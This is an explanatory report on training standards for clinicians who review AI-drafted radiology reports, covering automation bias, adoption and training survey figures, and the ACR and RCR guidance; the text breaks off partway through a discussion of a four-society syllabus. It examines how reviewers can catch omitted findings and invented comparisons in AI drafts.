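# Training standards for clinicians who review AI-drafted and AI-assisted diagnostic reports

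## What reviewing an AI-drafted report involves

A diagnostic imaging report is a doctor's written account of what an X-ray, CT, MRI or ultrasound examination shows. A radiologist, a physician who specialises in reading medical images, usually writes it, mainly for the clinician who requested the examination and will treat the patient partly on the basis of the report. Some software now marks suspected abnormalities on the images, and some writes the report itself. In an AI-drafted report, software produces the text from the images, and a clinician edits and signs it. The broader term, AI-assisted report, covers any report that a clinician writes with AI output in view, whether a mark, a score, a priority flag or a draft. The reviewer is the clinician who checks the output and signs the report. The training a reviewer needs depends on what the review involves, which varies with when the software's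 output arrives.

### From scan to signature

A technologist (in Britain, a radiographer) acquires the images and marks the examination as complete in the radiology information system (RIS), the department's database of requests and reports. The images go to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and displays them on screens around the hospital. The examination then joins a worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next case. The radiologist opens the images, reads the reason for the request, looks up earlier examinations for comparison and dictates into reporting software.

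The report has a conventional structure. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, suggests a body followed by an impression. The body contains the findings (what the images show, in anatomical and pathological terms) and any comparison with earlier studies. The impression gives the conclusion, a diagnosis where possible and advice on follow-up. A preliminary report may go out first if treatment cannot wait, but the final report is the definitive record. The College expects someone to proofread the final report, and accepts an electronic signature. Errors found after signing are usually corrected in an addendum attached to the report.

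AI analysis takes place between the scan and the worklist. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a British consultation draft of 2026, describes the sequence. Completing the examination triggers the transfer of the images to an AI platform, a separately hosted system that runs one or more algorithms. The platform returns its marks to the PACS and its text to the RIS, and a further message releases the examination onto the worklist. The College wants the analysis finished before the human reporter starts. This is convenient, but it means the AI result is already there when the radiologist opens the case.

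### Four kinds of output

A priority flag changes the order of the queue. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, ran a flagging system silently alongside normal work at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital group in Illinois. The system looked for unexpected pneumothorax, air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall and can collapse the lung. It flagged 78 of 97,651 radiographs, and the radiologist's final report recorded a pneumothorax in 56 of those. It flagged 24 of the 33 cases that met the criteria for urgent attention. So the reviewer has to check whether a flagged finding is present and read an unflagged examination with the same care as any other.

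A device's intended use is the task, patients and images that its authorisation covers. A triage tool's intended use may be only to sort the queue. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the American College of Radiology wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, advises against treating such a tool as a diagnostic device unless the practice has made an informed decision to use it "off-label".

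The software places marks and measurements on the image itself, such as a box around a lung nodule or a line across it with a length in millimetres. The reviewer checks that the box encloses a real abnormality and that the line begins and ends in the right places. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, calls errors in automated measurements "numeric, plausible-looking, and therefore dangerous", and recommends treating each value as preliminary until someone has checked the placement. The reviewer also has to consider what the software did not mark. The Royal College of Radiologists wants each platform to send a list of the abnormalities it evaluated. If a head CT tool evaluates only bleeding, skull fracture and infarct, the reviewer cannot take an unmarked scan as evidence that there is no tumour.

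Some products write only the impression. Synthesis Health's *Report assistant* (2026), for example, drafts the impression and recommendations from the findings that the radiologist has dictated. The radiologist has already read the images by then, which removes much of the danger. The radiologist still has to compare the impression with the findings, checking that no important finding has been dropped, "possible" has not become "probable", left has not become right, and the recommended follow-up fits. Any finding the radiologist failed to dictate will also be missing from the impression.

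Reviewing is most demanding when the AI drafts the full report. At Northwestern, a server collected each new radiograph once it was complete, one earlier study for comparison, the reason for the examination, the procedure name and the radiologist's name. Generating a report took a median of three seconds, and the radiologist could then open it as a template in the usual reporting software, check it, edit it and sign it. Radiologists edited the drafts substantially, with a median word error rate (words substituted, added or deleted, divided by the length of the draft) of 0.31 for chest radiographs and 0.63 for other body parts. Documentation took about 160 seconds on average with the draft and 189 without. Colleagues who rated 800 of the reports, without knowing which had begun as drafts, found no difference in clinical accuracy, though Huang et al. note that the study was not randomised.

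Radiologists edited ready-made text before AI. They often start from a template in which every organ is normal, and *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot with three readers and 20 chest CT scans, used one as its comparison condition. Radiologists know that "the lungs are clear" in a template is a placeholder, but in an AI draft the same words are meant to describe this patient's lungs. They are harder to distrust there because they may well be right.

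### One chest X-ray

Take an invented case. A 34-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden pain on the right side of his chest and mild breathlessness. No earlier imaging of him exists. His chest X-ray shows a small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung: a fine white line, which is the edge of the lung, and beyond it a dark strip without the usual lung markings. The software produces this draft:

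> Findings: Heart size is normal. The lungs are clear. No pleural effusion. No change since the radiograph of 12 March.
>
> Impression: No acute abnormality.

The draft omits the pneumothorax and cites a prior study that does not exist. Both kinds of error have occurred in real AI drafts. Of the nine urgent pneumothoraxes that the software failed to flag at Northwestern, radiologists had described eight of them as small, suspected or uncertain, while the software's drafts stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models single chest radiographs with no earlier images, and some of the resulting reports still contained comparisons. Depending on the model, between 0.3% and 17.4% of reports included something that could not have come from a single frontal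 image, and one report recorded a communication with a physician.

The reviewer of the invented draft has several checks available, and they do very different work.

| Check | The missing pneumothorax | The invented prior study |
|---|---|---|
| Proofread the draft | Reveals nothing | Reveals nothing |
| Compare impression with findings | Reveals nothing, since both omit it | Reveals nothing |
| Compare the draft with the request | Gives a hint: the draft leaves a likely cause of the pain unmentioned | Reveals nothing |
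| Look up the patient's earlier imaging | Reveals nothing | Reveals the error: there is none |
| Check each sentence against the image | May reveal it, if the reviewer's eye reaches the top of the lung | Shows only that this image cannot support the sentence |
| Read the image first, then compare with the draft | Reveals the gap, provided the reviewer sees the line | Reveals nothing without the patient's record |

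A reviewer who reads only the text cannot detect the missed pneumothorax. If a second man arrived with the same symptoms and no pneumothorax, a correct draft for him could contain exactly the same findings and impression. The difference between the two patients is in the images. Comparing the draft with the request comes closest to revealing the error, since an experienced reader knows that sudden one-sided chest pain raises the question of pneumothorax, but the reviewer still has to check the image for the answer.

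Reviewers can't judge a draft's accuracy by how well it is written either. Lim and colleagues had three thoracic radiologists rate reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing who or what had written them. The raters judged the language good or excellent in 88.0% of ratings for a model called Lingshu, against 78.1% for the hospital radiologists' own reports. But they found an unacceptable, clinically significant miss in 43.0% of Lingshu's ratings, against 13.9% for the radiologists, and Lingshu's reports missed all nine pneumothoraxes in the sample. The best model, AIRead, had such misses in 5.3% of its ratings, fewer than the radiologists. Its maker, Soombit.ai, is listed among the authors' affiliations. AIRead still missed two of the nine pneumothoraxes, as many as the radiologists did, so reviewers still need to check the top of the lung even when a draft is good.

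A department also can't simply hand the problem to a second program. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a preprint on AI-written clinical notes, tested five types of fix for automated checkers that overlook omissions, and none made the checkers usable on individual notes. Checking clinical notes is a different task from checking imaging reports, but the difficulty looks similar.

Checking the draft sentence by sentence catches false statements, including findings reported on the wrong side. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* notes that this error could send an intervention to the wrong half of the chest. But this check leads the reviewer only to places the draft mentions. To find what is missing, the reviewer has to search the whole image and then check whether the text accounts for everything there.

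After finding the pneumothorax, the reviewer adds it to the findings, rewrites the impression, deletes the comparison and telephones the treating clinician. The American College of Radiology lists pneumothorax among the findings that may need urgent communication, and if the reviewer had signed the draft unchanged, the clinician would not have received that call. A priority flag might not have helped. At Northwestern, the flag was based on the draft's text, so a pneumothorax missing from the draft would not raise one. The missing flag would therefore not be separate evidence that the patient had no pneumothorax.

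### Seeing the answer first

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to its rejection, makes it easy to sign a report containing this kind of error. According to research cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), the bias is stronger when the output is harder to verify. A faint line at the top of a lung, for example, is harder to verify than a broken thigh bone. The bias may also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists gave mammograms less visual scrutiny when the AI had missed the cancer.

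Anchoring is the influence of a first piece of information on later judgement, whatever its source. A colleague's remark that the film looked fine can anchor a radiologist just as a draft can. In the invented case, a reviewer who reads "the lungs are clear" and then mistakes the white line for a fold of skin shows anchoring. A reviewer who recognises the line as a probable pneumothorax, but signs anyway because the software is usually right, shows automation bias. Hiding the draft for a minute should help the first reviewer but may do little for the second.

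In an independent first read, the reviewer forms and records an interpretation before seeing any AI output. An unrecorded impression is easy to revise without noticing. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends something close to this for trainees and prefers AI marks that the viewer can switch on and off. Some systems instead return a copy of the image with the marks burned in, so the viewer cannot hide them. Even when the marks are hidden, a priority flag reveals part of the AI's result. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, observes that a case at the top of the list with an alert attached no longer offers the trainee a blinded first look.

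Recording a first read before seeing the draft takes time. Huang and colleagues measured a saving of 29 seconds per radiograph in a workflow that made the draft available from the start. We don't know how much of that saving would remain with a recorded first read, and a department that wants both the saving and the safeguard should measure it.

### Who answers for the signed report

The professional bodies are clear, at least in outline, about who is responsible. The Royal College of Radiologists states that radiologists will continue to hold medicolegal responsibility for image interpretation whether or not they have used AI. The American College of Radiology holds both the practice and its "qualified end-users" responsible and liable for the care they give. It uses that term for licensed practitioners who can read the images unaided and have training in the AI. The manual from Synthesis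 Health, a vendor, makes the reading physician "solely responsible". Who signs the report depends on the country. Elnaeem notes that suitably qualified sonographers in Britain issue their own ultrasound reports, while in the United States the interpreting physician signs.

None of these arrangements transfers responsibility to the software, but how a reviewer works may affect how others assign blame after an error. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), an interview with the researcher Michael Bernstein, refers to evidence that jurors' view of responsibility can depend on whether the radiologist reviewed the images once or twice when using AI.

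### Three things called training

If the signer is responsible for the report, a hospital will want to know that the signer has had training, but "training" can mean three quite different things.

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes general AI literacy as "the competency to critically evaluate and collaborate with AI systems". Courses in AI literacy might explain how models learn, why they can fail on unfamiliar patients and what automation bias is. A radiologist with this background knows that a draft may cite a study that does not exist.

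Instruction in one product is narrower and covers the tool's intended use, the images and data it receives, its known weaknesses and the switch that hides its output. A radiologist at Northwestern with this instruction would know that the model received only one comparison study, so it did not have the images to support a draft's statement about a trend over several earlier films.

Demonstrated competence at review means that someone has observed or tested the reviewer doing the job. The test might mix correct drafts with drafts that contain seeded errors, which are mistakes an examiner has deliberately inserted. The correct drafts help test whether the reviewer makes harmful changes, which are edits that make a correct draft wrong.

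A clinician may have some of the three but not the others. A radiologist with thirty years of experience reading chest films may spot the pneumothorax without ever having attended a lecture on AI. A resident who can explain in detail how a vision–language model works may still sign the draft without changes. A hospital cannot tell which kind of reviewer it has from a record of attendance at a course or a vendor's demonstration.

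## How quickly AI has spread in radiology, and how many reviewers have been trained

Trained reviewers are harder to count across a country than in one hospital, where somebody has a list of who signs reports. There are plenty of figures on AI adoption, some of them very good, but they are counts of devices, departments or examinations. Training surveys cover only the people who chose to respond, many of whom do not sign reports. Dividing one set of numbers by the other therefore does not give the share of reviewers who have had training. The figures are still worth knowing, partly because people quote them as if they showed that share.

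### Devices on the American list

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI medical devices that it has authorised for sale. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 entries from September 1995 to December 2025. The radiology panel, one of the FDA's categories for reviewing devices, accounts for 1,094 of them (76.5%). The list grew by fewer than two entries a year until 2014, but by 331 in 2025. The radiology panel has accounted for at least 76% of new entries every year since 2020.

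Golshani and Joseph count authorisations rather than products, so if a manufacturer obtains a second clearance for a device it already sells, they count both. An entry does not mean that any hospital bought the device. GigHz (2026), a software company that Golshani founded, states in its press release on the study that the count covers authorisation records, not clinical adoption. The dataset also lacks each device's intended use, so it cannot show how many devices sort the queue, how many mark images and how many write text.

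For someone writing a training standard, the list is mainly useful because it shows how quickly AI products are released and updated. At least 250 of the 2025 entries are under the radiology panel, and some of these are new versions of old devices. A radiologist may keep using a product under the same name long after the version she learned has been replaced.

### Departments that use AI

The best figure on actual use comes from Britain, where the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* found AI in use in 75% of radiology departments. The College surveyed the departments' clinical directors, and all of them replied, so departments keen on AI were not overrepresented. *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), also from the College, gives an older figure of 69%, which comes from the 2024 census.

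A department with one stroke tool counts the same in this figure as a department with ten products, and the figure doesn't show how many radiologists see the AI output. AI use also varies widely across the UK. Every hospital in Northern Ireland uses AI for something, while only 38% of Scottish health boards do.

Directors most often reported AI for image interpretation, in 58% of British departments, so reviewers in those departments may be writing AI-assisted reports. 41% used it for image acquisition, which may be an underestimate because the software can be built into the scanner and go unnoticed, and 26% used it to prioritise the queue. Only 11% used AI to draft reports.

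The College classes report drafting as administrative work, along with staff rotas and appointment management, and its 11% figure covers drafting of every kind. That could include tools that write only the impression, so the figure doesn't show how many departments have the harder job of reviewing full drafts.

In *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, the College argues that drafting has untapped potential because 24% of the departments using it reported a lower workload, the highest share for any use of AI. That 24% is probably only four or five departments. In the census, 52 English trusts (39%) had recruitment freezes, which implies about 133 trusts in England. England supplies over 80% of the census data, so the 11% of UK departments that use AI for drafting would be fewer than 20. Their experience may well be real, but it is weak evidence for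 a national policy.

The United States has no comparable census. Researchers there tend to survey the members of a professional society, and few members reply. According to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, about 47% of 215 respondents from the Society of Breast Imaging had implemented AI for detecting breast cancer. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (2026) reports a separate survey of the same society, sent to 2,264 members in May 2024, which drew 162 replies (7.2%). If radiologists who use AI are more likely to respond, surveys like these will overstate adoption, and with so few replies we can't tell by how much.

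Surveys of all doctors are larger but less informative about radiology. In the American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, 72% of 1,342 physicians said in 2026 that their practice included at least one use of AI, up from 48% of 1,183 in 2024. The 72% could presumably include both a family doctor whose software summarises notes and a radiologist who signs AI drafts all day.

A recent figure for Europe as a whole is hard to find. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, cites a 2022 survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 185 of 690 respondents (27%) had used AI for diagnosis. This can't be compared directly with the British 75%, which is a share of departments rather than people and comes from a census three years later that had a full response.

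### Drafting tools and the "Breakthrough" label

Three companies announced in 2026 that the FDA had given their report-drafting software a Breakthrough Device designation. Mosaic Clinical Technologies says a chest X-ray model from its AI laboratory, Cognita, received the designation in March and was the first generative AI model in radiology to do so. Aidoc's First Read, which also drafts text from chest X-rays, followed in June (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced its designation in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

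The designation gives a company prioritised contact with the FDA and is meant to speed up the review of a promising device, but it does not authorise the company to sell the device. The manufacturer still has to submit its evidence, and the FDA can still refuse. Harrison.ai's announcement describes its drafting software as investigational and neither cleared nor approved, and Mosaic's carries a similar warning.

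Harrison.ai also notes that only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorisation, though some of the others must still be in development or under review. A purchaser should therefore treat "FDA Breakthrough" in a sales presentation as information about the review process. The purchaser still needs to ask whether the regulator in the hospital's own country has authorised this version of the product, and for what intended use. If it hasn't, the purchaser should ask what legal basis a clinician would have for using it.

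One such basis is a research protocol, and one of these protocols has produced a very large number of AI drafts. Radiology Partners, Mosaic's parent company, has a network of more than 4,000 radiologists who interpret over 55 million studies a year for American hospitals and other facilities. Radiologists in its clinical practice use Cognita's models under a protocol intended to support FDA authorisation. The models use the current examination, the previous one and the clinical context to write observations. The radiologist confirms, edits or rejects these, and other software turns the confirmed findings into a report for signature.

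By Mosaic's count, the models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October 2026. X-rays made up about 6.3 million of these and CT about 1.7 million, and the models were producing over 37,000 new drafts every day. At that rate, they would draft about 13.5 million a year, or roughly a quarter of everything the network reads. Although the models are labelled "investigational", reviewing their drafts is already a large part of radiologists' work at the company.

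Mosaic's published results come from its own preliminary research. Its team ran the models on 237,905 past examinations that radiologists had read without AI. Panels of radiologists then checked a random sample of cases in which the draft, the original report or both contained a finding. The panels did not know which source a finding came from. Mosaic reports that the drafts contained enough confirmed findings missing from the original reports to raise detection by about 40% on average. It also reports that clinically significant errors were no more common in the drafts than in the radiologists' reports.

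This compares software alone with radiologists alone. It doesn't measure what a radiologist signs after reading the draft, which is what matters to the patient. The sampling also leaves out cases where neither the draft nor the report contained a finding, so the panels could not find anything both had missed.

Mosaic did measure how quickly radiologists worked with the drafts. Those who had read at least 50 drafted examinations were on average 27% more efficient on CT and 31% more efficient on X-rays than they had been earlier. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the drafts from the effect of anything else that changed in the meantime, and the average may leave out radiologists who disliked the drafts and avoided them, because they may never have reached 50.

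Mosaic says it monitors how often radiologists keep or change the AI's findings and how long they take to sign, so that it can spot over-reliance. Few departments are likely to have this useful information. But the company did not say in its announcement what training its radiologists received before reviewing their first draft, how many had completed it, or whether anyone had tested them. There is therefore no public figure for how many trained reviewers worked on the eight million drafts.

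### What the training surveys asked

The surveys of training are mostly small, and each asked a different question.

| Who answered | Year | Replies | What they reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European radiographers | 2022 | 96 | 8% had received AI teaching before qualifying | Li and colleagues |
| Radiology residents in Turkey | 2024 | 155 | 84.5% had no formal AI training | Li and colleagues |
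| Radiographers, radiologists and students in 25 countries | 2024 | 136 | 10.3% had received formal AI training | Li and colleagues |
| Imaging professionals in Switzerland | 2024 | 242 | 88% said no specific training was available | Li and colleagues |

Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing these percentages because the surveys differ in whom they reached and how many people replied. Some percentages also represent very few people, such as the 10.3% in the international survey, which represents 14. Still, the surveys all found that most respondents had received little or no formal teaching about AI, and they are unlikely to all be wrong about that.

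The table has little data on qualified radiologists, who sign most of the reports. The closest figure Li and colleagues give for them alone is from 2019, when 73.3% of 270 French radiologists said they had received too little information about AI. That figure is old for this field, and it doesn't measure how many had no training.

*R-AI-diographers* (Walsh, Stogiannos and colleagues, 2025), a larger and more recent survey, collected answers from 322 British radiographers and students between June and August 2023. It used snowball sampling, in which participants and colleagues pass the survey along, so its response rate cannot be calculated. Of the 408 options that respondents ticked, 70.8% were for no formal AI education, which does not mean that 70.8% of the 322 respondents lacked training.

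Most of these respondents would not be reviewers. Radiographers mainly acquire images, though some in Britain also report them, and only 43 of the 322 described themselves as advanced practitioners or consultants. More than half said they had never used AI, as far as they knew. The survey is therefore some evidence of how prepared the profession felt in 2023, but it has very little information about the people who check AI output before a report goes out.

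*Is There Enough AI Emphasis in Radiology Residency Programs*, by Hall, reports on a survey sent to 759 American residents, the doctors training to become radiologists. Replies came from 209 residents (27%) in 21 programmes, and about 24% of those who replied said their programme offered no teaching on AI. In an older British survey, reported by Health Imaging, only one of 149 trainees knew of any AI material in their programme. Both surveys asked what programmes offered, so they don't show how many residents attended the teaching or learned to check an AI draft.

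The newest figures come from the American Medical Association's 2026 survey of physicians in every specialty. The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* reports that 27% had received no AI training from any source and 92% wanted more.

These surveys don't show whether radiologists are better trained in 2026 than they were in 2024. The 2024 figure, 84.5%, is the share of Turkish radiology residents without formal training. The 2026 figure, 27%, is the share of American doctors without training of any kind, and most of those surveyed never report a scan. An hour with a vendor's representative would presumably count as training in the 2026 survey but might not in the 2024 one.

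At best, these figures measure how many people attended some teaching, usually of a general kind, and not how many have shown that they can review AI output. A figure comparable to the adoption numbers would cover every clinician who signed an AI-assisted report in a given period, and give the share who had received instruction in that product and the share who had passed a test of reviewing its output. No national figure of this kind was found for Britain, the United States or any other country.

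A hospital can work out how many of its own reviewers have been trained, which the national surveys did not ask. The radiology information system records who signed each report, and the AI platform should have a log of the examinations it processed. Matching the two gives a list of reviewers, which the department can compare with its training records. The first comparison may show embarrassing gaps in training, particularly among night cover and temporary staff.

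### Too few radiologists, and too little time

A shortage of radiologists is the main reason departments want AI, and it also makes training hard to arrange. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs for safe and effective care, a shortfall of 2,313 full-time posts. It expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. Between 2024 and 2025, demand for complex imaging grew by 9%, while the workforce grew by 4.3%. The College is campaigning for more training posts, so it has an interest in reporting a large shortfall, but international comparisons also suggest a shortage. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows* reports 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people in the UK, compared with an EU average of 12.7.

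Staff shortages delay patients' scan results. In England in 2025, 940,900 results took longer than the one-month target, according to the Clinical Services Journal's *Staff shortages cause dangerous delays to cancer diagnosis*. Aidoc and Harrison.ai, which sell drafting software, both cited slow American turnaround times when they announced their designations, and the chairman of Radiology Partners spoke of a "crippling radiologist shortage".

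So far, AI has done little to reduce the workload of British radiology departments. Among directors whose departments use it for image interpretation, 13% said it had reduced the workload, 15% said it had increased it, and most saw no change. One radiologist told the College that AI slowed down the reporting of acute stroke scans, because each result had to be checked and any wrong one explained in the report. The College points out that some tools were new when it collected the data, so their benefits may not have appeared yet. Even so, a department that relies on AI to free up time for training may not get that time.

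A half-day course for 20 radiologists takes ten working days of reporting time, not counting preparing cases and marking tests. In Britain, this time would normally come out of "supporting professional activities", the part of a consultant's contracted week reserved for work such as study, teaching and audit. The College wants every doctor's job plan to include at least 1.5 of these sessions a week, with more for those who train others, and wants clinical work to stop taking up that time.

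In the British census, 83% of clinical directors were concerned that shortages were harming training, though the question was about training in general, not AI. In a 2024 survey reported in *"What Program Directors Think" VI* (Choe, Kamath and colleagues, 2025), American programme directors named the shortage of radiologists and high clinical volumes among the greatest challenges to teaching residents. An AI course would have to compete for the same hours and often the same teachers.

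Departments short of radiologists also send scans elsewhere. The UK spent £241 million in 2025 on private companies to read them, and 654 consultants, about one in ten of those licensed to practise, now do most of their work for such companies. Nine in ten radiology leaders worry that outsourced reports need double-checking. If an outside radiologist reads a scan with AI output in view, a bad draft poses the same risk to the patient, but the hospital's training records won't include that radiologist. The hospital would have to put its training requirement in the contract and ask the company for evidence that its radiologists have met it.

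## What professional bodies ask of reviewers

A hospital that puts a training requirement in a contract has to say what the training consists of, and the professional bodies are the obvious source. American and British radiology bodies have published extensively on this since October 2025. They broadly agree that a reviewer should be able to read the images unaided, should know what the tool can't do, and is responsible for the signed report. But none of the documents described below sets a number of training hours, a test, a pass mark or a renewal deadline. They differ mainly in how close they come to setting such requirements.

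### The ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter

The council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* at its annual meeting in May 2026. Under the College's usual timetable, it took effect on 1 October. SIIM (2026), the informatics society that helped write it, calls it the industry's first comprehensive "operating manual" for AI in clinical work. Most of it covers choosing, testing and monitoring software, and the parts about reviewers are short.

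The definition of a qualified end-user requires a licence, the ability to interpret the images without the AI, and specific training in the AI model, including the ability to assess whether its output is valid. The definition applies to one model at a time, so a radiologist who qualifies for a tool that marks bleeding on head CT doesn't automatically qualify to review drafted chest X-ray reports.

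The ACR requires reviewers to meet the qualifications in its existing practice parameter or technical standard for the type of scan in question. It also lists what reviewers should understand. The list is rather abstract, so the table below turns each item into a question that a reviewer of drafted chest X-ray reports might have to answer.

| What the reviewer should understand | A question about a drafting tool |
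|---|---|
| The input the model needs and the data it uses | Did the model receive the earlier film, or only today's? |
| Regulatory clearance and intended use | Does the authorisation cover drafting, and does it cover children? |
| The nature of the output and how to interpret it | If the draft doesn't mention the ribs, did the model assess them? |
| Capabilities and limitations | How often does the model miss a small pneumothorax? |
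| Effects of image quality, protocol and machine | Is it less accurate on portable films taken at the bedside? |
| Effects of patient characteristics | Did the manufacturer test it on patients as old as ours? |
| Effects of disease prevalence | When it reports a pneumothorax here, how likely is that to be right? |

A tool's positive results are less reliable where the condition is rarer. Suppose a tool detects 95% of pneumothoraxes and correctly clears 95% of patients without one. Among 1,000 trauma patients, 200 of whom have a pneumothorax, it will report 190 real ones and 40 false ones, so 83% of its positive results are right. Among 1,000 outpatients, only 20 of whom have one, the same tool will report 19 real ones and 49 false ones, so only 28% are right. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, say that hospitals commonly have a lower prevalence than the one on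 which a tool's FDA clearance was based. One of the remedies they suggest is more user education, to reduce over-reliance and alert fatigue.

A reviewer could answer every question in the table and still sign the draft that left out the pneumothorax. The answers are facts about the tool, but the definition also includes the ability to judge a particular output. Towards the end of the parameter, the American College of Radiology again makes this point, recommending that only people who can accurately assess the truth of the output use the technology. The parameter doesn't describe how a practice would teach this ability or check whether someone has it.

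The wording is also weaker for evidence of training than for qualifications. Reviewers "must" have the qualifications for the type of scan, and they "should" understand the model. The ACR only recommends that practices have documented training procedures suited to the complexity of the clinical use. It encourages supplemental training after a tool has been in use for some time, so that users can share the problems they have found and report them to the practice's AI governance group, which oversees its AI tools.

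The ACR includes training logs among the records a practice should keep for each model, along with the version number and the results of local acceptance testing. It doesn't specify what goes into a log. A list of names and dates, showing who attended, would seem to be enough.

Before local acceptance testing, the practice should agree on the performance it will accept from the tool on its own cases, and those measures should inform the training users receive before deployment. This one-sentence recommendation is more useful to a trainer than most of the section on training. For example, if the practice's test includes portable films and the tool does badly on them, reviewers should be told before they see their first AI draft.

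The ACR says that after deployment a practice "may" monitor whether reviewers engage with the AI output and how often they override or change it. The aim is to find users who might benefit from more training and models that aren't performing as expected. The same override rate could indicate either problem. Suppose one radiologist changes the findings in 8% of drafts and a colleague with a similar mix of cases changes them in 1%. The first may be correcting real errors that the second misses, or may be making harmful changes to good drafts. Someone has to look at the images to find out, and the override rate is a reason to do so. A department that used the rate as a score would probably teach its radiologists to make more edits.

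The parameter gives the least guidance on software that drafts full reports. Its scope includes generative AI, but the ACR also states that foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks) producing a "holistic output" are not currently under FDA regulation for patient care and, at the time of writing, were not marketed for such use in the United States. Yet radiologists are already reviewing such drafts in large numbers under Mosaic's research protocol. For models outside FDA regulation, the ACR recommends additional oversight, possibly including an ethics board's review, more resources for monitoring and extra legal advice. It adds nothing about training the people who check the output, although this output is the most demanding to check.

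In its preamble, the ACR calls the parameter an educational tool, says it does not set a legal standard of care and cautions against using it in litigation. A practitioner may depart from it for good reason, though one who departs substantially may want to record why in the patient's notes. In a footnote, the ACR supports its position on the standard of care with a 2013 Iowa case, in which the state's Supreme Court refused to treat an ACR standard on fluoroscopy (live X-ray imaging) as a national rule on who could perform the procedure. But the same footnote cites a concurring opinion in a 2003 Arizona case, according to which medical societies' published standards can help a court decide what duty a doctor owed. A hospital therefore can't rely on the preamble to keep the parameter out of court.

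### What an ARCH-AI badge means for training

The ACR also runs a recognition programme, the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI), which is older than the parameter. Utano and Hudnall, writing for the ACR's own press, date its introduction to June 2024. Coombs and her co-authors say that lessons from it informed the parameter, but their account is not independent. Cook, one of those co-authors, chaired the committee that wrote the parameter, and the other two work for the ACR.

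When the ACR announced the parameter, it said practices that implement AI responsibly can earn the designation. It named five areas that the parameter and the designation both cover: governance, an inventory of tools, local acceptance testing, monitoring, and privacy and security. User training isn't among the five, although both documents have a few lines on it.

The designation goes to a facility, which attests that it meets the criteria. According to the ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information*, a recognised centre documents its training procedures for users and distributes each model's instructions for use, in which the manufacturer describes what the tool does and how it performed in testing. The ACR recommends supplemental training but does not require it. A centre could therefore apparently meet the training criteria with a written procedure that consists of sending everyone the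 instructions. The criteria don't mention training logs, so a centre that also wants to follow the parameter would have to add them.

The two documents also conflict on who should be in the governance group. ARCH-AI's criteria include a clinical champion, a clinician who promotes the tool. The parameter excludes the champion because members should be impartial about the model they are considering. The parameter's rule seems better, and a department might extend it to training. Someone who campaigned for a tool may know it best but is perhaps not the ideal person to teach colleagues when to distrust it.

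Coombs and colleagues describe the criteria as "intentionally not prescriptive", so that organisations can fit them to their own circumstances. This flexibility is reasonable for a programme that has begun to spread abroad. The ACR has announced the University Hospital of Bern as its first participant outside the United States. But the flexibility also means that patients and employers can learn very little about any individual reviewer from the badge. The ACR said in 2025 that it was building an accreditation programme on ARCH-AI, and accreditation could require more.

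Recognised centres also register for Assess-AI, the ACR's national registry for monitoring AI tools in use. The registry extracts the findings from each signed radiology report and compares them with the AI's output for the same examination. It shows a site how often the two agree and lets staff open the cases where they differ, which trainers could use for teaching. The agreement rate is a poor measure of how well radiologists review AI output, though, because they may have seen that output before writing the report, and a department that accepted everything the software produced would have perfect agreement.

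### The four-society syllabus

The most detailed American attempt to say what people should learn came seven months before the parameter. Kitamura, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, wrote on behalf of the ACR, SIIM, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. They divide the people who deal with imaging AI into four roles:

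- Users work with the output.
- Purchasers evaluate the product and buy it.
- Physician collaborators contribute clinical knowledge while a model is in development.
- Developers build the model.

Reviewers are users of the software. A radiologist who also sits on the committee that buys it is a purchaser too, and has to consider upgrade fees and whether the patients in the manufacturer's study resemble the hospital's own. A colleague who only signs reports probably doesn't need to consider upgrade fees.

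For users, the syllabus has five headings: the properties of AI algorithms, using them effectively, their limitations, their safe use, and the importance of user feedback. An appendix breaks these down. Much of the discussion covers the same ground as the ACR's list, including intended use and how accuracy can fall when patients, scanners or imaging protocols differ from those in the model's training data, but three points go beyond that list.

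The first is that AI has "distinctly non-human failure modes", which users need to recognise to resist automation bias. The invented prior study in the chest X-ray example is one of these. A tired colleague may well overlook a faint white line, but is unlikely to compare the film with one that never existed. A radiologist who checks an AI draft as she would a resident's report may therefore miss this kind of error.

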